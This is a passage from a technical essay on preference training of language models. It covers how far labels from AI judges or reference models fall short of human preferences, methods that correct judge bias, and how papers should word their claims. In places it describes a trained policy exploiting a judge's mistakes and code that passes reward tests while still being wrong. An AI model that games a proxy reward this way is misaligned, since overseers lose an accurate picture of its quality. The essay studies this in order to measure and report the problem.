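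1. Generate responses from the current policy and from π0, and have the judge estimate how often the current policy wins.
2. On the human-labelled pairs, measure the difference between judge and human labels, and reweight it to represent a contest between the current policy and π0.
3. Subtract the weighted difference from the judge's estimate, update the policy, and repeat.

Write P(π) for the true human win rate of π over π0, g(a, b) for the probability that people prefer a to b, and ĝ for the judge's version of it. In the regret bound, π̂_H is the developer's estimate of the model that wrote the human-labelled responses:

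P(π*) − P(π̂) = O( η + √(d·(1/n + 1/N)) + d·(1/n + 1/N) + ‖π_H/π̂_H − 1‖·‖ĝ − g‖ )

The η appears because the regret leaves out the KL penalty that training includes. The final term is the product of the error in the estimate of π_H and the error in the judge. If each is 0.1, the product is 0.01. If the developer knows π_H exactly, the product is zero however bad the judge is. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because only one of the two parts has to be right.

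However, the theorem also assumes that ‖ĝ − g‖ goes to zero, so it doesn't cover a judge with a lasting bias. An earlier result in the same paper comes closer to covering such a judge. For a fixed policy and a known π_H, it bounds the remaining effect of the judge's error by a term that shrinks like 1/√n. This bound is hard to extend to a policy that training has chosen.

Unlike the DDPO bound, this one has no ν beside the human labels, so a better judge doesn't improve the rate in n. But it compares probabilities instead of single labels, so randomness in people's choices doesn't count as judge error. With enough judge labels and an accurate judge, DIPO's estimate of the win rate has the smallest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach.

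DIPO's weights depend on the current policy, so the human-labelled data must cover the responses the policy produces throughout training. The theorem requires π/π_H to stay below 1/ε, but this ratio, like the coverage coefficient, can become very large as the policy changes. The algorithm clips large weights, which never happens in the theorem. Clipping shrinks the correction on the responses the policy has started to favour, so the judge's bias remains there.

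### The experiments with DDPO

Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on three tasks: completing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising forum posts, and answering single messages. They simulated the judge by flipping 40% of the "human" labels at random, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. They trained one policy with plain DPO on the mixture, one with DDPO, which applies the correction, and one on all the true labels. In a fourth experiment, they used a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) as the judge and a larger one (Qwen3-30B) in place of people.

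| Task | "Human" labels | Judge labels | Scorer | Plain DPO | DDPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 40% flipped | Sentiment classifier | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries | People | 40% flipped | GPT-4o-mini | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue | People | 40% flipped | GPT-4o-mini | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

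For film reviews, the win rates are against the starting policy's completions, and for the other tasks they are against reference answers. The last three rows use the less random of the two sampling settings.

DDPO closed 77% of the distance between plain DPO and all true labels on film reviews, and about 90% on the other two tasks with flipped labels. With a real model as the judge it closed 60%. All four results favour the correction, but random flipping is an unusually kind form of judge error. If a share p of people prefers response a, flipping 40% of labels turns p into

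0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This probability is above one half whenever p is, so flipping makes preferences look weaker but never reverses a majority. With a fifth of the labels restored, the mixture's preference probability is 0.32 + 0.36p, which shrinks small reward gaps to about 36% of their size. Plain DPO on the mixture therefore behaves much as if η were almost three times larger. Lowering η might have recovered part of the loss without human labels, but the experiments don't test this.

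Real judges can differ systematically from people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges with human volunteers on the same 30 pairs, in which one response used markdown formatting. Four of the judges chose the formatted response 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, while GPT-4o was within 3 points. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but a bias of this size can reverse a ranking. If 40% of people favour the formatted answer and a judge's rate is 30 points higher, the reward gap changes from −0.41 to +0.85. Randomly flipping 40% of labels would move it only to −0.08. The DDPO theorem covers directional bias as well as random error, but the experiments have not tested directional bias directly. The experiment with the weak judge comes closest, and the correction recovered least there.

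The experiments also lack a baseline trained only on the true labels, which DDPO had for 20% of the pairs. With preferences near 50–50, a label with a 40% chance of having been flipped carries about 4% as much information as a true one, so all such labels together are worth about 16% more true labels. In the problem with one gap to learn, the DDPO correction does worse than using the true labels alone, with about 60% higher variance at ν = 0.4. Training a language model is a different problem, and the extra pairs may help in other ways, but without that baseline the experiments can't show whether the judge's labels contributed anything.

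People supplied the labels in two of the four experiments but did not score the results of any. In the weak-judge run, Qwen3-30B both defined the target and scored the results, as a gold model does.

The DIPO experiments go further in this direction, since DIPO needs labels on new responses throughout training. Qwen3-1.7B, the weak judge in the table, was the "human" in two of them because its labels were surprisingly good. In a third, Qwen3-30B was the weaker judge and gpt-oss-20b was the "human". DIPO beat plain IPO in every comparison, for instance by 87.44% to 79.86% on film reviews, where training on all the true labels gave 96.44%. It did not always beat Sampled IPO, an offline method with no correction. On summaries at the more random setting, with gpt-oss-20b as the "human", Sampled IPO won 74.55% and DIPO 67.83%.

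### Which pairs should people label?

According to *Metric Match* (2026), the usual practice is to correct a judge with human labels on a random subset of pairs. Choosing the subset differently can make the correction less noisy for the same labeling budget. The noise comes from pairs on which the judge and people disagree, so human labels help most where disagreement is likely.

Suppose that 10% of pairs differ in formatting, and that the judge disagrees with people on half of those pairs and on 2% of the rest. Random selection puts 10% of the human labels on formatting pairs. The best allocation selects each pair with probability proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate in its group, which puts 36% of the labels on formatting pairs. After reweighting to correct for the uneven selection, this allocation needs 58% as many labels as random selection to reach the same precision.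 *Metric Match* uses the judges' own labels to decide which texts people should annotate. Every pair must keep some chance of selection, because a bias in pairs that people never see will go undetected.

In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which pairs the judge should label when a separate pool of human labels already exists. In their model, the log odds of a human choice are X·θ, where X is the difference between the two responses' features and θ gives the weights people put on them. The judge's log odds are X·θ + W·a, where W lists the features that may sway the judge and a is the unknown size of their effect. The judge's labels reveal only this sum, so the design should pick pairs that help separate X·θ from W·a.

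Suppose the judge has an unknown length bias, and let s be the share of selected pairs in which the better answer is also the longer one. Each label then carries roughly 4s(1 − s) of the information it would carry if the size of the bias were known, which is 100% at s = 0.5 and 36% at s = 0.9. At s = 1, a preference for quality and a preference for length produce identical labels, so the labels give no information about θ. A design that ignores the bias might choose pairs with s near 1 because it overestimates how informative they are.

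Du and colleagues choose the pairs that minimise the leading term of the regret. This term accounts for the information lost to the unknown bias and weights each error in θ by how much it changes the policy. They prove that, for a given design, no estimator can do better than this leading term in large samples, in the worst case near the truth, and they construct an estimator that attains it. As in the background section, the regret is η·KL between the learned policy and the best policy under human rewards, so the target is people's preferences.

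How much the judge's labels help depends on what we assume about its bias. In a simulation with 3,840 judge labels and 3,840 human labels, an estimator that correctly assumed the judge's bias was constant had a regret (multiplied by 3,840) of 0.70. Ignoring the bias raised this to 27.6. Allowing a separate, unrestricted bias for each of the six kinds of comparison gave 4.0, the same as using the human labels alone. This is because judge labels add no information when their bias is unrestricted, however many there are.

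In practice, developers have to learn W from earlier data, and errors in that estimate can make the new design worse than the one that ignores the bias. The new design did worse with a quarter as many historical pairs as judge labels, but better with twice as many.

On archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the new design reduced regret by 29.1% relative to the matched design that ignored the bias, averaged over 17 judges. This regret is computed with a reward model fitted to other human votes, so it still measures fidelity to a model. On held-out votes, the new design predicted people's choices 58.27% of the time, against 58.22% for random selection, a difference well within the noise. The budgets of 32 to 512 human labels exclude the 8,575 comparisons, with both human and judge labels, used to learn X and W.

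### Bounding the bias without human labels

Collecting human labels is slow, so it would be convenient to limit a judge's bias without any. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a guarantee of this kind. They take a batch of responses D and make an altered copy D′ by changing one response in a way that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting. Let M(D) be the list of scores that their procedure outputs. They guarantee that

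P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

so an alteration of the chosen type rarely moves the scores by more than τ. The procedure first measures the judge's sensitivity Δ, the root-mean-square change in its scores under such alterations. It then pulls all scores towards a central value, adds random noise and issues the guarantee if Δ, after the shrinking, is below τ·√(δ/2). For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 the limit is 0.035, so a judge with a sensitivity of 0.35 would need its scores compressed to a tenth of their spread.

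The guarantee comes mainly from the compression, since it holds for any amount of noise up to a maximum, including almost none. Feuer and colleagues note that less noise makes the scores more useful. But compression only shrinks the gaps between scores and preserves their order, so if the judge ranked a padded answer above a concise one, the padded answer still scores higher afterwards. Training on scores compressed to a tenth has the same effect as making η ten times larger.

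In tests with four judges on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the judges' original rankings. Those rankings include the judges' biases, so a high correlation means that the adjustment changed little and isn't evidence of agreement with people.

The target is what the judge would have decided without the bias, and Feuer and colleagues write that this ideal judgement "is not necessarily correct". Their framework does not guarantee accuracy, so a judge that reliably rewards invented citations, whatever the formatting, would pass. The guarantee applies to one batch and one kind of alteration, and extends to unmeasured biases only if their effect is no larger than that of the measured ones.

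They contrast their method with the earlier Trust or Escalate, which does bound the probability that a judge agrees with people. Trust or Escalate needs human-labelled data for calibration, works only for pairwise comparisons, and lets the judge abstain when its confidence is low.

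## How a paper should state the gap

Authors who train a policy on preferences can claim that it does well according to a reference model, the choices of a stated group of people, or what people want. Each claim needs different evidence, and authors can usually make clear in one sentence which one they mean.

### Three levels of claim

A fidelity claim is about a named reference model. It needs the theorem's assumptions to hold for that model's labels, and it needs no evidence about people. It could read:

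> Assuming [conditions], with n labels from [model, version] and penalty weight η, the policy's penalised reward under that model is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

In a population claim, a group of people replaces the model as the source of the reference reward. Those people have to supply either all the labels or a random subset large enough to correct a judge's labels, as in the DDPO method of Xia and colleagues.

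> With n labels from [who, recruited how], who had [time and tools] and followed [instructions], and assuming [conditions], the policy is within ε of the best policy under the reward that describes their choices.

A paper's claim should include the instructions given to annotators because they change the labels. Lambert and Calandra note in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) that annotators usually work from detailed guidance on which styles or values to prioritise. The labels therefore partly record the developer's preferences. Lambert and Calandra add that preference data come from a closed set of prompts and people that doesn't match the end users.

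An intent claim says that a policy is near the best by people's standards, and it needs bounds on both extra terms in the transfer inequality. People can estimate the trained policy's term by grading a sample of its answers. They can't estimate the other term this way because nobody has the human-best policy to sample from, so few papers could support an intent claim.

Improvement over the starting policy π0 is a more realistic target, because both policies exist and people can grade both:

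gain in h = gain in r* − (E_π̂[r* − h] − E_π0[r* − h])

In the three-response example at η = 0.05, the policy gains 0.22 under the reference. The reference overrates the trained policy's answers by 0.09 more than it overrates π0's, so the gain for people is 0.13. An intent claim could then read:

> Under [reference], the trained policy scored G higher than π0. [People] graded N answers from each policy under [conditions]. Compared with their grades, the reference overrated the trained policy's answers by at most e more than π0's, so the gain by these graders' standards is at least G − e.

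This requires people to grade on the reference reward's scale, which is often impractical. It is simpler to have them compare answers from the two policies, and for the paper to report how often they prefer the trained policy's answer. In both cases the graders' judgments stand in for the intent reward h, so the claim is reliable only if the graders have the time and ability to check the answers.

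### Three published claims, rewritten

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that XPO "converges to a near-optimal language model policy", whether or not the initial model covers good answers. The theorem supports nearly all of this. What the sentence lacks is the function under which the policy is near-optimal:

> Given enough Bradley–Terry labels from one labeller, human or AI, XPO converges to a policy that is near-optimal under that labeller's reward minus the KL penalty, even if the initial model rarely gives good answers.

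The conditions on exploration, the policy class and exact optimisation can stay in the theorem. The rewritten sentence keeps XPO's main advance, a guarantee that doesn't depend on π0's coverage.

The abstract also describes XPO as more sample-efficient than DPO variants without exploration "in a preliminary evaluation". A claim closer to the evidence would be that XPO reached chat scores comparable to an existing pipeline's, as judged by language models, with a quarter as many generated responses. Xie and colleagues defend the chat benchmarks by citing roughly 90% agreement or rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, but such a figure provides little information about XPO's narrow lead over DPO.

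The claim that χPO is "provably robust to overoptimization" is harder to rewrite because the last word has two meanings. Huang and colleagues introduce overoptimisation as a loss of true quality that occurs because a reward model is an imperfect proxy for human preferences. What they prove is robustness in the statistical sense, as a guarantee that the policy competes with any policy that π0 covers well. The abstract only needs a few more words to match:

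> χPO is provably robust to overoptimising a reward estimated from limited preference data.

A longer version would add that the guarantee is relative to the labellers' own reward and assumes their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The experimental claim can stay as strong as it is if the paper states that GPT-4o was the scorer.

Xiong and colleagues say that UltraRM-13B "will be used as the ground truth reward model". This is almost a correct statement of a fidelity experiment, because "used as" tells the reader that the truth is stipulated. The wording elsewhere is more misleading. They describe the 52,000 labels that the hybrid method requests during training as a budget of "online human feedback", although UltraRM supplied all of them. A reader who starts at the results could easily conclude that people had judged the new responses. An accurate version would be:

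> We use UltraRM-13B as our reference model to label the pairs, select the DPO checkpoint and score the policies. With 77,000 of its labels, the hybrid method reaches a mean UltraRM score of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for DPO.

A second sentence can report the GPT-4 check. The evidence for the algorithm is unchanged. Xiong and colleagues conclude that RLHF benefits from online exploration, and their experiment shows this for a policy that learns from UltraRM and is scored mainly by it.

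### What to report

Six items would let a reader decide which of the three claims a result supports.

1. **The reference model and its version.** A judge's prompt belongs here too, since changing the prompt can change r*.
2. **How the labels were drawn.** This means who wrote the responses, how the authors chose the prompts, and whether the reference's higher score always won or only won with the Bradley–Terry probability. Xiong and colleagues give the exact GPT-4 version, its temperature and the use of both presentation orders, but they describe the test prompts as "a random sample of 100 hand-selected prompts", which leaves it unclear how far chance decided the selection.
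3. **Whether the labeller and the scorer are the same model.** If they differ, it helps to know whether they share a base model or training data. The same question applies to whatever chose the final checkpoint.
4. **Which assumptions hold by construction.** Bradley–Terry does if the experimenter samples labels from the logistic function of a gold score. Realizability does only if the learner's class contains the gold model.
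5. **The strength of the KL penalty and the divergence reached.** The penalty weight alone may mislead, because papers define it differently. The divergence shows how far the policy has moved from the responses on which anyone checked the reference.
6. **Human agreement with the reference on the final policy's outputs as well as on π0's.**

The sampling temperature at test time belongs with the fifth item, since changing it changes the policy. Xiong and colleagues found that every model got its highest gold reward at a temperature of 0.7 and considerably lower rewards at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. A theorem about π applies to the distribution that training produced, which corresponds to sampling at temperature 1.

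Papers most often leave out the sixth item, and the three-response example shows how much it can matter. Suppose people and the reference reward each choose the response they score higher, and an auditor compares a response from the trained policy with one from π0.

| Pairs compared | Share on which people and the reference agree |
|---|---|
| Two responses from π0 | 99.8% |
| One from π0, one from the policy trained at η = 0.1 | 98.5% |
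| One from π0, one from the policy trained at η = 0.05 | 90% |
| One from π0, one from the policy trained at η = 0.02 | 2% |

A sample of 100 pairs from π0 has an 82% chance of containing no disagreements, while a sample of 100 that includes responses from the policy trained at η = 0.05 would contain about ten. Training makes overrated responses common, so auditing the final policy takes far fewer human labels than searching π0's outputs for rare mistakes.

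A paper that reports how often a judge agrees with people should also report how often people agree with each other. Xiong and colleagues cite a typical rate of about 70%. If every pair of responses had the same majority share, that rate would imply that about 82% of people were on the majority side. A judge that always sided with the majority would then agree with a randomly chosen rater about 82% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other. Without the human figure, a reader can't tell whether 75% agreement is poor or close to the limit.

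Training papers could copy the human audit in *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models comply with research-integrity norms. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between the people and the two judges. The judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses overall but on 92.4% of those to covert requests, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden. A training paper could report agreement separately for responses from π0, an intermediate checkpoint and the final policy.

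### How far existing guidance goes

Most recent guidance on language-model judges concerns evaluation. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's model family, version, size, access date and sampling parameters, the final prompts, and the reason for choosing the model. It also recommends stating whether the judge was used alone, in an ensemble or alongside people. The paper criticises studies that refer only to "ChatGPT" or to "off-the-shelf" models. It also mentions training, giving the collection of preferences for safety alignment as an example of pairwise judging.

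These details cover the first item on the list and part of the second. When the training labels come from a judge, these details identify r* and help others reproduce it. But they describe only the judge, and the size of the transfer gap also depends on the policy.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that comes closer to the third item. On it, authors report whether a model served as an evaluator, which judges text that other models wrote, or as an annotator, which labels text that no model wrote. This distinction is useful for many studies, but it doesn't separate a judge that labels a policy's responses for training from a judge that scores the finished policy. Both count as evaluators because both read model-written text, even though the first supplies r* and the second tests the result.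 Adding a question about whether any label from the judge, or from a model trained on its labels, reached the policy during training would separate the two roles.

In medicine, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends writing unambiguous prompts and publishing them. It points to TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist with items for different study designs, and to FLAIR, a checklist for radiology. It also notes that a checklist can guide a study's design as well as its write-up. This is particularly relevant to preference training, because a team that plans a human audit of the final policy has to arrange to save the policy's outputs and budget for graders before the first run.

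Feuer and colleagues word the limit of their guarantee well. In a separate paragraph on its scope, they write that it is "not a distributional generalization guarantee over unseen contexts". A similar paragraph after a regret theorem would name the labeller and the comparator. A paper's numbers also have to be consistent. Feuer and colleagues' abstract gives the tolerance τ as 0.5, but their paragraph on experimental settings gives 0.05, which is ten times as strict.

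### Objections

Theorists would be right to say that their theorems need no correction, whatever their introductions say about human values. In a theorem, r* is a variable, and a result that holds for any reward function that generates the labels is stronger than one that holds only for human labellers. This is why the rewritten XPO claim loses so little. The problem arises when an experiment uses a particular model as r* and the discussion still calls it "ground truth". The term then refers to the labeller in the proof, to UltraRM in the experiment and, for many readers, to human judgement in the conclusion.

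Specialists may not need a reminder that these are different functions. But Lambert and Calandra say that RLHF engineers commonly treat a model as improving as long as its reward rises, which assumes an unproven correlation between the reward and later evaluations. They also warn that when researchers study one part of the process without holding another fixed, the reward, the evaluation and the measure of preference agreement can contaminate one another. Naming the labeller and the scorer takes only a clause and makes such contamination visible.

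Another objection is that human labels are proxies too, so a paper that swaps UltraRM for crowdworkers has only replaced one proxy with another. The objection is serious, as the hurried raters who chose the persuasive wrong answer show. A judge that checks citations could be closer to h than those raters are, and calling their labels "human preferences" would then overstate the evidence more than calling the judge's labels "AI feedback" would. The population claim therefore names the people, how much time they had and what instructions they received, and is separate from the intent claim.

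The choice of proxy still matters, because a proxy is a useful check when its mistakes differ from those of the reward that trained the policy. A small group of people with an hour per answer will also make mistakes, but the policy hasn't learned to exploit those mistakes over thousands of training steps. For the same reason, if people supplied the training labels, the audit should use different people or give them more time.

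Cost is a better reason for leaving out an audit, though an audit costs much less than training labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 comparisons are enough to estimate the human win rate of one policy over another to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. At an hour each, they would take 740 hours, while 100,000 hurried labels would take 5,000. A theory group that can afford neither can still make a fidelity claim, which is all that a test of a regret theorem requires.

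A paper has the least need to state the gap where a program can check the answer. Lambert and Calandra give code execution and unit tests as examples of feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If r* is 1 for a correct solution to an arithmetic problem and 0 otherwise, it measures correctness exactly. The transfer terms for correctness are then zero, and regret under r* is exactly the difference between the best policy's rate of correct answers and the trained policy's.

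The exception covers only the property that the program checks. In the coding experiment of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, for example, code could pass the tests used for the reward and still be wrong. A correct answer can also be too obscure for the person who asked the question to understand. Authors can state this limit exactly by writing, "The reference is correct about whether the final number is right, and we make no claim about the explanation."

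A perfect checker also violates the preference theorems' assumption of a finite reward gap, because its verdicts never vary. Sampling noisy labels from the checker's scores would satisfy the assumption but discard information. Training directly on the scores avoids the problem, and the relevant guarantees are then those for learning from observed rewards.
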